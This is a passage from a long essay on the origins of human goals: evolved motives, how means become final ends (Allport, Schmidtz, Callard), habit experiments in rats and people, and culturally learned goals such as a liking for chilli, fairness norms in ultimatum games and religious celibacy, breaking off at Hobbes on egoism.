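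Marco Del Giudice defends the idea of evolved motives by describing how they might work. In his model, each motive is a control system for a problem such as finding a mate or staying safe, and it influences behaviour through emotions. For example, when a toddler loses sight of her mother, the attachment system makes her anxious, and the anxiety makes getting close to her mother an urgent goal. A general planning system then works out how to get round obstacles such as a sofa. Researchers have built several computer simulations of the attachment system, so its workings have been specified in some detail. Del Giudice thinks competence belongs to the general planner, though, and doesn't give it a system of its own.

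Murayama and Jach respond that his model still leaves a lot out, including how the planner represents goals and how competing goals produce a single action. They also see no good evidence that any broad motive controls more specific goals. Another commentator, Andrea Scarantino, objects that motives must be causes, because changing people's motives changes what they do. Murayama and Jach answer that when teachers learn to give pupils more choice and the pupils do better, this shows that the training works, but not that it works by satisfying a need for autonomy. They compare broad motives to the equator or the average person, which are useful to talk about but don't cause anything.

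If they are right, attributing the student's ambition to a need for competence would only group it with other behaviour that looks similar, without tracing it to a drive.

### How could anyone show that a motive evolved?

Even a mechanism that researchers understand in detail might not be a product of natural selection. In readers everywhere, a particular region of the brain specialises in recognising written words. This specialisation is useful, but writing is less than 6,000 years old, too recent for selection to have built a mechanism for reading. The region must therefore acquire this role as people learn to read.

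Smith (2019), in *Is Evolutionary Psychology Possible?*, argues that evolutionary psychologists have no way to rule out this sort of mistake. Smith, a philosopher, accepts that the human mind evolved. Her target is the claim that particular mechanisms in it survive from the Stone Age and still do the job for which selection favoured them. In a shorter version of the argument, ProSocial World's *Why Evolutionary Psychology (Probably) Isn’t Possible* (2020), she sets out what they would have to show:

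- The present mechanism does what selection favoured some ancestral mechanism for doing.
- It does so because it descends from that ancestral mechanism, and not because similar experiences shaped both.
- The researchers have matched the right present mechanism with the right ancestral one.

She calls this the matching problem. Maung (2024) explains in *The matching problem for evolutionary psychiatry* that biologists can solve it for the heart. Fossils show that early vertebrates had similar hearts, their many living descendants still have hearts, and models show which kinds of heart pump blood most efficiently. But thoughts leave no fossils, and the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived about six million years ago. Nobody knows enough about early human life to calculate how much a given motive would have helped or harmed survival and reproduction.

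Smith also doubts that researchers can say what they are trying to match. Evading predators could be one task with one mechanism, or many smaller tasks, such as spotting a leopard and deciding when to run. The same difficulty produced lists of 5, 7 and 15 motives.

Edward Hagen, an evolutionary anthropologist, replied on ProSocial World that Smith had solved the problem herself. She accepts that the blink reflex evolved to protect the eye, partly because other mammals and birds have it too. No one needed fossils or the genes for blinking to reach that conclusion. Hagen argues that comparison with other species should also be good enough evidence for a mother's attachment to her baby. He concedes that traits found only in humans are harder to explain this way. Researchers still disagree about whether selection favoured language itself or language is a by-product of other abilities.

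The biologist Jerry Coyne thinks much of evolutionary psychology is untestable storytelling, but in *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (Why Evolution Is True, 2020), he objects that Smith's standard is too strict for any trait in any creature. Biologists look for the best explanation of the evidence they have, and they draw up family trees of species without a fossil of every ancestor.

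Hagen and Coyne are right that Smith asks for too much. But looking for the best explanation only works when the competing explanations predict different things, and sometimes they don't. Maung gives the example of depression. Some researchers think it is a breakdown of an evolved mechanism for regulating sadness. Others think it is an evolved response that used to help people give up on hopeless projects, and still others think it is one that still helps people solve their problems. Counting depressed people's children today wouldn't show how their ancestors fared.

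Experiments can sometimes rule out learning as the source of a desire, as the salt-lever experiment did. But no researcher could bring up children without other people to see whether they still wanted company or respect.

### The case of status

Status is a good motive to test because it appears in some form on all four lists. In 2015 Cameron Anderson and colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that the desire for status is fundamental. They found that people's well-being and health appear to depend on how much others respect them, that people watch their standing closely and react strongly to losing it, and that this holds across cultures. These findings are evidence that people want status now, but more is needed to show that selection gave them the desire.

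Hagen would first look for a problem in ancestral life that the desire for status would have helped to solve. Pick and colleagues suggest that respected people probably had better access to resources and mates. The studies linking men's status to their number of children support this, but they measured men's status, not their desire for it. A skilled hunter might win respect without caring about it. The studies also covered only men, though women care about status too.

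Hagen would also expect an evolved desire to develop in nearly everyone. Average agreement with the statements about status was above the midpoint in 54 of the 61 national samples in the survey. This is weaker evidence of an evolved desire for status than it looks, because the participants answered a written questionnaire. Reading would have appeared just as universal among them, although humans did not evolve to read.

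Evidence from infants is more useful here because they have had less time to learn. Lotte Thomsen and colleagues reported in 2011 that babies of about ten months looked longer when a large block with eyes made way for a small one, as if they had expected the larger one to win. This suggests that babies understand something about rank very early, but it doesn't show that they want high rank.

The comparison with other species is better evidence. Many primates compete for rank, and high-ranking males usually mate more, so human ancestors probably competed too. But people also gain status by being good at something others admire. In 2001 the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White called this prestige and argued that it is unique to humans. A chimpanzee that threatens its rivals may share a motive with a violent gang leader, but it is much harder to see what motive it shares with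 someone who hopes to win a poetry prize.

Some people seem to want status for its own sake. In an experiment that Bernardo Huberman, Christoph Loch and Ayse Önçüler reported in 2004, people gave up some money to gain status that brought them no material benefit. This desire could still be learned. From infancy, attention and approval come along with food, comfort and play, so respect might become appealing by association, much as the bell did for Pavlov's dog.

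I think natural selection probably made people sensitive to how others rank them, because the evidence from primates and babies would otherwise be a strange coincidence. I am much less sure that this sensitivity is a single inborn desire for status. It may be several narrower drives, such as a dislike of being pushed around and a pleasure in being watched with approval.

The desire for status alone can't explain why the student chose surgery. She could also have won respect as a judge or a footballer, and in some communities she would have won more by giving away everything she owned and entering a convent.

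## How does a means become a goal in its own right?

Suppose natural selection gave people a desire for respect, and the student first thought of surgery because she wanted respect. Twenty years later, she might hardly care what anyone thinks of her and still want to operate. Her goal would have come from an evolved drive, but that drive would no longer be the reason she has it. Many goals may have begun this way, as means of getting food, safety or approval, and then lasted after people stopped pursuing them for those reasons.

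### The sailor who became a banker

Allport (1937), in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, argued that adult motives normally develop by a means becoming a goal in its own right. One of his examples is a sailor who came to love the sea while struggling to earn a living. He is now a wealthy banker and no longer needs the sea to support himself, but he longs for it more than ever. Another is a musician who practised because somebody had insulted his playing. Nobody insults it now, but he loves his instrument more than anything else.

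Allport's most striking case is a mother who didn't want her child. At first she looks after him because she is afraid of the law and of what the neighbours will say, and perhaps because he might support her in old age. As she cares for him, she comes to love him. He grows up to be a criminal who drains her savings, and the neighbours now criticise her for indulging him. Her original reasons for looking after him have all gone or now count against it, yet she sticks by him. But this may not be a case of a means becoming a goal. If a mother's attachment to her baby is an evolved response that needs some time together to develop, as many biologists think, then her love didn't grow out of her fear of the neighbours, which only kept her near the baby long enough for the attachment to form.

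Allport accepted that every adult purpose has a history going back to infancy, possibly to instincts and more probably to a baby's bodily tensions. He denied that these origins still supply the motive: "Whatever bond remains, is historical, not functional." He compared this to modern Athens, which grew out of the ancient city but doesn't depend on it to keep going. He was arguing against Freud and against McDougall, who thought a collector's enthusiasm and a philanthropist's kindness both drew their energy from the parental instinct.

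### Do hidden rewards keep the sailor longing for the sea?

Behaviourists had a simpler explanation. Surroundings that a person associates with past rewards can make him want the same activity again. An angler who has always fished in fine June weather, for example, will want to fish on a fine day in the city. Allport thought this made motives depend too much on chance. It also didn't explain why the angler will get round obstacles and put other wishes aside to go fishing.

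B. F. Skinner later offered a better version. In a passage quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 5*, he suggests that controlling the physical world is rewarding no matter what else a person lacks, and that this may explain crafts, art and games such as billiards. On this view, the musician who used to play to silence his critics still plays for a reward, because he now enjoys making the instrument do what he wants.

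Skinner may well be right about the musician, but his reply does little to weaken Allport's argument. If the musician played for applause, playing would still be a means, and he would lose interest without an audience. If playing well is itself the reward, then he wants to play for its own sake, and Skinner has only suggested what keeps him wanting it. Critics can always suppose some other reward, but they explain very little unless they can say what it is and what would happen without it.

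McDougall's objection was harder to answer. If means turn into motives through practice, the things people have practised most should attract them most, but hardly anyone longs to get dressed. Allport accepted the point and narrowed his claim to say that a skill motivates people only while they are still mastering it. A learner is eager to drive, but once she drives well she does it only to get somewhere. Nobody ever finishes mastering art, science or love, so these can motivate people for a lifetime. This works for the musician, but it is hard to see how it applies to some of Allport's other examples, such as the city-dweller who misses the hills where he grew up, since he isn't trying to master a skill.

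### Spoiling the reward

Allport also cited experiments, including one in which rats that had learned a habit while hungry often carried on with it when they were full. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, reported another way to test whether an animal is still working for its original reward. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, describe the procedure:

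1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. The researchers then gave the rats pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. They did this several times, until the rats were eating fewer pellets. Other rats had the pellets and the illness at separate times.
3. The rats could then press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything.

The lever delivered nothing in the last step, so that the rats couldn't learn then that pressing it brought something nasty. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets still pressed less than the others. If the lever simply triggered pressing, the illness should have made no difference, so the rats must have been pressing to get the pellets and must have remembered that the lever used to bring them.

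But a means can keep its appeal for a while after the end has lost its value. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to get sugar water through two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. They made half the rats ill immediately after a session with the sugar water and the other half six hours later, too late for the rats to connect the illness with the sugar. The next day, the rats that had been made ill immediately did the second action less than the other rats but did the first just as much. In another experiment, rats also cut back on the first action if they had tasted the sugar water again after being ill. The first action seems to have kept its value until the rats found out that they no longer liked what it led to.

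### When does an action become a habit?

With much more training, rats often go on pressing for food they no longer want. Researchers call this a habit because the surroundings trigger the action whether or not the animal still wants the result. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, by de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), reports that numerous studies have produced habits in rats this way. But the evidence is mixed even for rats. López, Soto and Bura (2016) note a study that contradicts the usual finding, and *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* cites many in which long training did not produce a habit.

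Dickinson proposed in 1985 that a habit forms when an animal stops noticing that working harder brings more reward, so the amount of practice may not be what matters. Because a well-trained rat presses the lever at a steady rate, it never finds out what would happen if it pressed less. Dickinson found that even short training could produce habits if the rate of pressing made little difference to the rate of reward.

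Researchers have had a much harder time producing habits in people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues taught 31 people to press keys for two snacks, then had them eat one snack until they were sick of it. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those who had trained for three days kept pressing. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to get similar results and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid an electric shock to the wrist, with either 6 or 99 practice trials. The researchers then disconnected one of the electrodes while the students watched. Students who had practiced more were no more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist.

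Two other teams also failed to repeat Tricomi's result, but most of their participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack even after a single day of training. The teams concluded that one day was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these people still wanted the snack, because they may not have eaten until they were full or may have been saving some for later. So they used money instead of snacks, and told 107 students that one of the two rewards would now cost them money. About two-thirds of the students clearly changed their behavior, and most of the rest adjusted a little. The clear changes came from 31 of the 55 students who trained for one day and 40 of the 52 who trained for three, whereas a growing habit would have made the share smaller after three days.

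People probably do form habits in the laboratory but usually override them when they have time to think. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people practised responding to symbols for 4 or 20 days and then had to learn new responses to some of them. When they had very little time to prepare a response, they often gave the old one, especially after longer training. With more time, they gave the new one.

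### A habit is not a new goal

The overtrained rat resembles Allport's sailor in that both carry on after the original reward has stopped mattering. Allport himself grouped similar cases together. Alongside the sailor and the musician, he listed nervous tics and rats that were still scratching their ears a month after an experimenter had irritated the ears, even though the ears had healed.

But a habit differs from a final end, because a habit only repeats old behavior, while someone with a final end can invent new ways to reach it. If the banker wakes at four every morning because that was when his watch began, he has a habit. He may find it a nuisance, and he wouldn't set an alarm to make sure it happened. His longing for the sea, however, could lead him to buy a boat, or to move to the coast if he couldn't afford one, though he never did either as a sailor.

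Spoiling the original reward can't distinguish the two, because the behaviour should continue in both cases. To tell them apart, you would also have to block the person's usual way of acting and see whether they looked for another. The habit experiments therefore give Allport less support than they seem to. They don't count heavily against him either, because three days of pressing keys for snacks is very different from a working life.

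### Kate becomes a surgeon

People can also acquire a final end on purpose. Schmidtz imagines Kate, a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but badly wants to do something. She wants to settle on a career, so she chooses surgery and goes to medical school. In time she comes to pursue surgery for its own sake.

Kate chose surgery because it would give her a career, but that need not be her reason for pursuing it now. Schmidtz calls her teenage goal of having a career a "maieutic" end, from the Greek for midwifery, because she achieves it by coming to have another end. If Kate had wanted surgery only for the prestige, she would have no reason to carry on once she stopped caring about prestige. But her teenage wish for a career has been satisfied, and she can keep surgery as a goal without it.

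An obvious objection is that Kate still wants to have a career, so she may operate in order to have one. Schmidtz replies that we can value something without pursuing it. He values his car, but he has to chase it only if the brake fails and it rolls down the hill. Similarly, Kate can be glad to have a career without trying to get one.

The objection is stronger when it appeals to a broader wish. Schmidtz thinks such goals come from a wish to find things to live for, and Kate may still have that wish after she has found some. He answers with an example in which Kate marries because she wants someone to love, and her husband dies in a car accident. If her husband had been only a means of having someone to love, she could start looking for a replacement straight away. But she remains devoted to *him*, although her devotion no longer gives her what she once wanted from marriage.

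This is convincing about husbands, and it suggests a way to test whether surgery has become a goal in its own right for Kate. Suppose she injures her hand and can no longer operate, and a friend offers her an equally secure and well-paid career in hospital administration. She has lost very little if she only ever wanted a career, so if she grieves for surgery, she has come to want something more specific.

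Schmidtz doesn't claim that everyone gets their goals this way, and says it is an empirical question whether people's reasons for pursuing an end stay the same as their reasons for choosing it. They often do, as when someone takes a job for the money and still does it only for the money 30 years later. Kate can't make herself love surgery by deciding to. She has to grow into it, which is easier if she is good at it. She also likes playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it will never give her the sense of competence that surgery can.

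Schmidtz also gives evolution a role. Humans start out wanting to survive, he argues, but this wish weakens in people who have nothing to live for, so it leads them to look for something to live for. Once they find it, they also want to survive for its sake. He compares the original drive to a launching pad, which does its job "by being left behind". He gives no evidence that the wish to survive does weaken, and many people with little to live for are still terrified of dying. But he says a wish for happiness or a dislike of boredom could have the same effect, so his argument doesn't depend on the wish to survive.

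### Working towards a value you don't yet have

Kate fully understood her teenage reason at the time, but the philosopher Agnes Callard is interested in people who don't yet understand theirs. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes a student who takes a class in classical music because she wants to learn to appreciate it. The music still bores her, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. She is there because she thinks the music has a value she can't yet properly appreciate, not for the chocolate or a good grade.

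Callard calls this aspiration, and distinguishes it from ambition, in which a person pursues something whose value she already grasps, such as money or fame. The reasons an aspirant can explain seem too small for the effort she is making, and she expects to understand only later the reason that would justify it. Callard argues that an aspirant can still act rationally on her partial grasp of that reason, knowing that it is partial.

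This fits many medical students better than Schmidtz's account does. An 18-year-old may sense something fine about being a good surgeon without being able to say what it is. A sceptic could reply that she wants to be like a particular surgeon she admires, and that training and experience explain the rest. That may often be how people start, but a student who only wanted to resemble her hero would have no reason to worry that she had missed the point of surgery, and aspirants do worry about this.

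Aspiration also makes it harder to trace a goal back through a chain of reasons. The student is working towards a value in the music that she doesn't yet know how to describe, so if she gives only the reasons she fully understands, she leaves that value out.

### Old genes and old goals

The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubts that people's goals divide neatly into means and final ends, and compares them to genes. Almost every plant depends on its genes for making chlorophyll, and these hardly ever change, because they came early, later genes evolved to work with them, and almost any change would now break something. A biologist could treat them as the plant's purpose and the other genes as ways of passing them on, and would get some predictions right, even though evolution doesn't favor chlorophyll for its own sake.

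Ngo thinks human values develop in much the same way. Children start with a few values and find strategies for satisfying them. These strategies become fixed, and further strategies develop around them. By the time Kate is 45, her friendships, her daily routine and her idea of herself may all depend on surgery. She would then find surgery very hard to give up, whether or not it is a final end in any deeper sense.

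The comparison explains well why some goals last, but it doesn't replace the distinction between means and ends. Someone who eats spinach only for her health will stop if she learns that it does her no good, but someone who likes the taste may not, even if both have eaten it since childhood. A person also doesn't want something for its own sake just because a lot depends on it. A mortgage, for example, is very hard to get out of, but people don't want one for its own sake. A set of goals that support one another, like the farmer's circle of land and money, still needs something that the person wants anyway.

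Ngo's account also can't fully explain how people come to love things. Some people fall in love with climbing on their first afternoon, before anything else in their lives could depend on it.

### Why she wants it now

A drive explains a current goal well when the drive is still active, as thirst is when a thirsty woman wants water. Hunger explains how the banker first came to the sea, but it can't be what draws him back now. In Tinbergen's terms, hunger explains the development of his goal but not its current causation.

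Drives may still help sustain his longing for the sea. If people are born enjoying mastery or company, the sea may still offer him both. But the bank could too, so these drives don't explain why he wants the sea in particular. You would have to look at his years on board and what he came to see in them to explain that.

Kate's case is harder to judge from the outside, because surgery still brings her respect. It would help to know whether she would give up operating to become her hospital's director, a more prestigious job. If she took the job and never missed operating, her old desire for respect would probably explain much of why she operates now. If she turned it down because she couldn't bear to stop operating, that desire would explain much less, even if respect was all she wanted when she started.

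## Which goals come from culture?

Kate came to care about surgery largely through her own experience of it, but people also pick up goals from those around them, sometimes despite an inborn dislike. Small children, for example, hate the burn of chilli, yet more than two billion adults enjoy it. Nothing is damaging the mouth, but it seems to burn because capsaicin in the chilli activates nerve receptors that normally respond to heat.

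### Learning to like a burn

The psychologist Paul Rozin spent a month in a village near Oaxaca, in southern Mexico, where people ate chilli with almost everything savoury. He told WGBH's *How do we grow to like the foods we once hated* (2015) that everyone there over the age of four or five loved it. The village's dogs and pigs also ate chilli every day, in leftovers, but when Rozin offered a few of them a choice between a cheese cracker and a cracker with hot sauce, none preferred the sauce. He later reported that a few American pets had come to like burning tastes, so learning to like them isn't quite unique to humans.

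Eating chilli often may dull its burn, but people who like it still seem to feel it. Rozin and Schiller (1980), in *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans*, compared Mexican villagers with Americans and concluded that people who like chilli are not insensitive to it. The villagers ate it at least three times a day and the Americans fewer than three times a week, according to Siebert, Lee and Prescott (2022), in *Chili pepper preference development and its impact on dietary intake*. The villagers needed about twice the concentration to notice the burn, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. Later research has found more numbing. In a study of 32 Americans, people who liked chilli rated the burn 5.8 on average, compared with 15.0 for people who didn't eat it.

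Numbing wouldn't make anyone seek out the burn of chilli, though it could make the burn easier to bear. Scientific American's *On Capsaicin* reports that Frito-Lay tried to sell Mexicans corn chips with the flavour of chilli but none of the burn, and the product failed. Many of the people Rozin and Schiller tested preferred a burn just below the level they found unbearable.

It is less clear what turns the dislike into a liking. Villagers gave their children small amounts at first and gradually increased them, which seems to be enough to produce the change. Chilli may also gain appeal from the food it comes with, or from the approval of older siblings. Rozin and Schiller suggest that people may enjoy the burn, as they enjoy a roller coaster, because they know they are not in danger. Among the Americans, 46% of those who liked chilli said their parents had introduced them to it at home, compared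 with 6% of those who didn't like it.

One evolutionary explanation is that people in hot countries use spices because spices kill germs, but Siebert and colleagues cite an analysis of 93 countries that found little evidence for this. Evolution explains why chilli hurts much better than it explains why anyone wants it. The villagers still feel the burn, but they enjoy it because they grew up among people who ate chilli at every meal.

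### Evoked or transmitted?

Tooby and Cosmides describe culture as the product of evolved mechanisms in people who live in groups. They accept that people adopt ideas from one another, but they think much of what looks like tradition is "evoked", meaning that the same inborn mechanisms respond differently to different conditions. They compare this to jukeboxes that all hold the same records but play one determined by their location. All the jukeboxes in Brazil would play the same song without having copied it from one another.

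Food sharing is one example. The Ache, who foraged in the forests of Paraguay, shared meat with the whole band but kept more of their gathered plants within their own families. Hunting depends heavily on luck, so even a good hunter often comes home with nothing. If people everywhere are inclined to share food when luck decides who has it, the Ache could have had different rules for meat and plants without learning either rule from their grandparents.

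In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) put more weight on cultural transmission. They argue that humans needed knowledge built up by earlier generations, as well as cleverness, to survive in the many habitats they have spread to in the last 60,000 years. People who can't judge what works can copy the majority or someone others admire. A boy who copies the best hunter in camp doesn't know which of the man's habits help him hunt, so he may copy the man's arrows, prayers and ambitions.

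Children seem to notice whom others admire. In 2012 Maciej Chudek and colleagues showed three- and four-year-olds a video of two adults in which bystanders watched one of them for ten seconds. The children's odds of copying this adult were more than twice their odds of copying the other. If the bystanders had watched her choosing food, the children copied her food preferences but not her use of tools.

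The two accounts make different predictions about a group that moves. Suppose some herding families settle in a city. If their goals are evoked, the families should soon want much the same things as other people in similar circumstances, even without mixing with them. If their goals are transmitted, the families should keep them for generations and change mainly when they start copying different people. The migrants' grandchildren would provide a better test than the migrants, because conditions in childhood might set an evolved mechanism.

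Some changes in goals look evoked. In 2020, concern about disease rose sharply within months in Brazil and the United States, although people were also hearing constant warnings. Other goals persist long after the conditions that produced them. In 2013 Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn studied people whose ancestors had farmed with ploughs, which favour men's upper-body strength. Women from these backgrounds were less likely to have paid jobs. This was true even of immigrants' daughters who had grown up in the United States, where it is hard to see what would evoke a norm that arose from plough farming.

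### Copying pointless steps

People can inherit goals with a long history only if they copy fairly faithfully, and children copy more faithfully than seems sensible. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to get a reward out of a box with a stick. The demonstration included useless steps, such as poking the stick into a hole in the top. When the box was opaque, both the chimpanzees and the children copied these steps. When the box was transparent and they could see that the stick only hit a barrier, the chimpanzees mostly left out the useless steps, but the children kept copying them. Psychologists call this overimitation.

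Overimitation makes more sense outside the laboratory. Bitter manioc, a root that many Amazonian peoples eat, contains cyanide, and making it safe takes several days of grating, washing and waiting. A cook who left out a step might notice nothing wrong for years.

These children wanted the reward from the start, so the experiment shows them copying a means rather than acquiring a goal. Ben Kenward's 2012 study is more relevant. It found that preschoolers often protested when a puppet left out the pointless step, as if they now thought the step was the right thing to do. Children also differ in how much they overimitate. Richard Berl and Barry Hewlett found in 2015 that, in the Congo Basin, the children of Aka foragers did it much less than the children of neighbouring Ngandu farmers.

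### Dividing money in fifteen societies

The best-known evidence that people's sense of fairness varies between cultures comes from the ultimatum game. One player receives some money, often about a day's wages, and offers a share to an anonymous second player. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A second player who cared only about money would accept any offer, so a first player who expected this would offer as little as possible. In industrial societies, people usually offer between 40% and 50% of the money.

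In 2001 Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported the results of this game in fifteen small-scale societies:

| Society | Country | Average offer |
|---|---|---|
| Lamalera | Indonesia | 58% |
| Ache | Paraguay | 51% |
| Shona | Zimbabwe | 44% |
| Orma | Kenya | 44% |
| Au | Papua New Guinea | 43% |
| Achuar | Ecuador | 42% |
| Sangu | Tanzania | 41% |
| Gnau | Papua New Guinea | 38% |
| Tsimane | Bolivia | 37% |
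| Kazakh | Mongolia | 36% |
| Torguud | Mongolia | 35% |
| Mapuche | Chile | 34% |
| Hadza | Tanzania | 33% |
| Quichua | Ecuador | 27% |
| Machiguenga | Peru | 26% |

People seemed to play according to the customs of their daily lives. The Lamalera hunt whales in large crews and divide each catch carefully. The Machiguenga do little with people outside their families, and they made low offers that others nearly always accepted. Among the Au and the Gnau, where accepting a large gift puts a person in the giver's debt, some players refused even offers of more than half.

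Offers tended to be higher in societies where people bought and sold more and where making a living required more cooperation. Together, these factors accounted for 68% of the variation in offers between societies. That figure is rough because the study covered only fifteen societies and the researchers ranked them on both factors themselves.

A first player might also offer half only because he fears a refusal. In a second round of studies, published in 2010, Henrich and colleagues therefore included a game in which the second player must accept any offer. They also measured market involvement by how much of its food a household bought. Across the games, people in a society that bought all its food would be expected to offer 10 to 20 percentage points more than people in a society that bought none. Followers of a world religion such as Islam or Christianity also offered more.

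The link with markets fits either account. Dealing regularly with strangers might evoke fairness towards them, or people might have learned a norm of fairness that allowed markets to grow. The link with religion fits transmission better, since people acquire a religion from others.

Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace challenged the cultural interpretation in 2011. They ran a similar game in 16 villages of the Pahari Korwa, a single ethnic group in central India, and found that play varied about as much between villages as it had between whole societies in earlier studies. The villages' size and surroundings seemed to matter more than their shared culture. Henrich and colleagues disputed the comparison the following year. But even if Lamba and Mace are right about the Korwa, the refusals of generous offers in New Guinea are hard to explain without local ideas about gifts.

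### How does a norm become something people want?

Marianne Freiberger, who moved to England from abroad, says she can't jump a queue because the idea causes her pain. In *Conform to the norm* (Freiberger, 2017), she uses this example to introduce a model by Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson. They wanted to know how natural selection could have produced people who value following norms in itself, even though people who jump queues get served sooner.

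In the model, each simulated person has 40 chances in life to join in some group effort and to punish those who don't. The person chooses whatever gives the highest value of:

u = (1 − n) × p + n × (v₁x + v₂y)

Here x is 1 for joining in and 0 for staying out, and y is 1 for punishing and 0 for not punishing. The material payoff is p, and v₁ and v₂ are the values of joining in and of punishing under the norm. The inherited number n, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the person internalises norms. Someone with an n of 0 cares only about the payoff, and someone with an n of 1 only about the norm.

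Suppose a man would be 0.5 better off staying at home than joining a hunt, and the norm gives joining a value of 1. Leaving aside his choice about punishing, he will join if n, the strength of his tendency to internalise norms, is greater than 0.5 × (1 − n), which is true when n is above one third. If the others will punish him for staying at home, and the punishment takes away 0.4 of his benefit, he gains only 0.1 by staying and will join if n is above one eleventh. With punishment, even a weak tendency to internalise norms can therefore change what people do.

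Gavrilets and Richerson simulated 10,000 generations, starting everyone with an n (the degree to which a person internalizes norms) of no more than 0.05. More successful groups were more likely to survive, and within each group the more successful members had more children. In one run, most people were selfish for over 2,000 generations, then n rose sharply and most people began to join in. The abstract of *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* reports that n evolved much more easily when the norm was to punish shirkers, and that a norm of only joining in was not effective. Most people ended up with a middling n, but some runs also produced a few who would sacrifice anything for the group and a few whom norms didn't affect at all.

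Internalising a norm is therefore advantageous when enough people punish shirkers and cooperative groups outlast others. Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, repeated the simulation with 121 combinations of the values a norm gives to joining in and punishing. They found that valuing cooperation too highly can reduce cooperation. When the norm gave joining in a value of 1 and punishing a value of 0.5, only about 3% of people cooperated. Kido and Takezawa think that shirkers exploited those who had internalised the norm. When people already had some tendency to follow the majority, more than 70% cooperated under the same norm.

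The model does not explain where norms come from. Gavrilets and Richerson fixed v₁ and v₂ in advance, and their norm always favours the group effort, whereas real norms have included binding girls' feet. They also assumed that people could want to follow a norm for its own sake. The simulation shows that this desire could spread, but not how a child develops it. *How we learn social norms* suggests three ways: a norm may become part of a person's moral values, represent what most people do, or serve as a default when she is unsure. Only the first clearly makes the norm a final end, while a default is more like a habit.

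It is also easy to mistake obedience for internalisation. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* points out that following a norm is in a person's own interest if others punish those who break it. A better sign of internalisation is that someone follows the norm even when nobody would find out if they broke it.

### Why take a vow of celibacy?

Some anthropologists think lifelong celibacy can benefit the celibate person's relatives, even though it looks like a clear case of culture overriding an evolved drive. If a family has too little land to divide, sending one son to a monastery leaves more for his brothers, who can then marry and have larger families.

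Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits*, found some support for this among Buddhist herders and farmers in western China. Men with a monk for a brother had more children than other men, and grandparents with a monk for a son had more grandchildren. A reply, *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, notes that women with a monk for a brother had no such advantage. It also objects that Micheletti and colleagues compared the monks' sisters-in-law with other women by their age at first birth, not by how many children they had. It is also possible that only prosperous families can spare a son.

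In *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices*, Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace (2026) looked for the same pattern in 352 societies, 51 of which had some form of lifelong religious celibacy. Such celibacy was more common in monogamous societies and, with less certainty, in those where people inherited land. Monks tended to be more common where the groom's family paid for the marriage, and nuns where the bride's family paid, though the evidence for nuns was weak.

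These results fit the evoked account quite well, since parents in distant places seem to have responded to similar pressures in similar ways. But religion also mattered. Differences between religions explained about twice as much of the variation in whether a society had celibacy as shared ancestry did, estimated from the similarity of languages. Hindu families in India faced ruinous dowries and still had no tradition of nuns. Scarce land may give parents a reason to send a son to a monastery, but they can do so only if there is one that will take him.

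The parents' reasons also don't explain why the son would want to go. Thomas Aquinas was the youngest son of a noble Italian family, which sent him as a small boy to the rich abbey of Monte Cassino, hoping he would become its abbot. At about 19 he instead joined the Dominicans, a new order whose members lived by begging. His brothers kidnapped him, and the family held him for about a year, but he wouldn't give in. The family's interests explain why it chose Monte Cassino, but to explain why he chose the Dominicans, you would need to know whom he had met while studying in Naples and what he admired in them.

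Celibacy can also spread through cultural transmission without benefiting relatives. The Shakers, a Christian sect in America, gave up sex and still grew to several thousand members by taking in converts and orphans. They kept celibacy as a goal for as long as they could recruit, much as small-family norms can spread among people who leave few descendants.

### Is a learned goal still an evolved one?

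In *Beyond nature versus culture*, Nettle (2024) argues that evolutionary and cultural explanations don't compete, because organisms can only acquire culture through evolved mechanisms. This is true, and it rules out the idea that people are born as blank slates. But people can inherit the capacity to learn from culture without inheriting a particular goal, just as Mayr's gosling inherits a tendency to follow the first moving thing it meets, whatever that is.

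A capacity to learn goals explains more about people's goals if it limits which ones they can learn. People can come to enjoy a burning mouth, sad films and exhaustion, but nobody seems to learn to enjoy nausea. The tendency to copy admired people also makes some goals more likely than others, but it still allows very different goals, because a community can admire a warrior, a banker or a beggar.

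If a baby from the village near Oaxaca had grown up in Oslo, she would still get thirsty, and she would probably still care what her friends thought of her. But she might well hate chilli, despite having the same evolved capacity to like it as her cousins in Mexico.

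## Is every goal selfish in the end?

People can learn to enjoy the burn of chilli or to refuse a generous gift, so their goals vary widely. A cynic could accept this and still say that everyone seeks their own benefit. On this view, the villager eats chilli for her own pleasure, the man who joins the hunt wants to feel like a good member of the group, and culture only changes what people must do to benefit themselves.

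Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that "of all voluntary acts, the object is to every man his own good". His friend John Aubrey recalled that Hobbes once gave money to a sick old man in the street. A clergyman asked whether he would have done so if Christ hadn't commanded it. Hobbes said he would, because the man's misery pained him, and the gift relieved them both.

### What egoists claim

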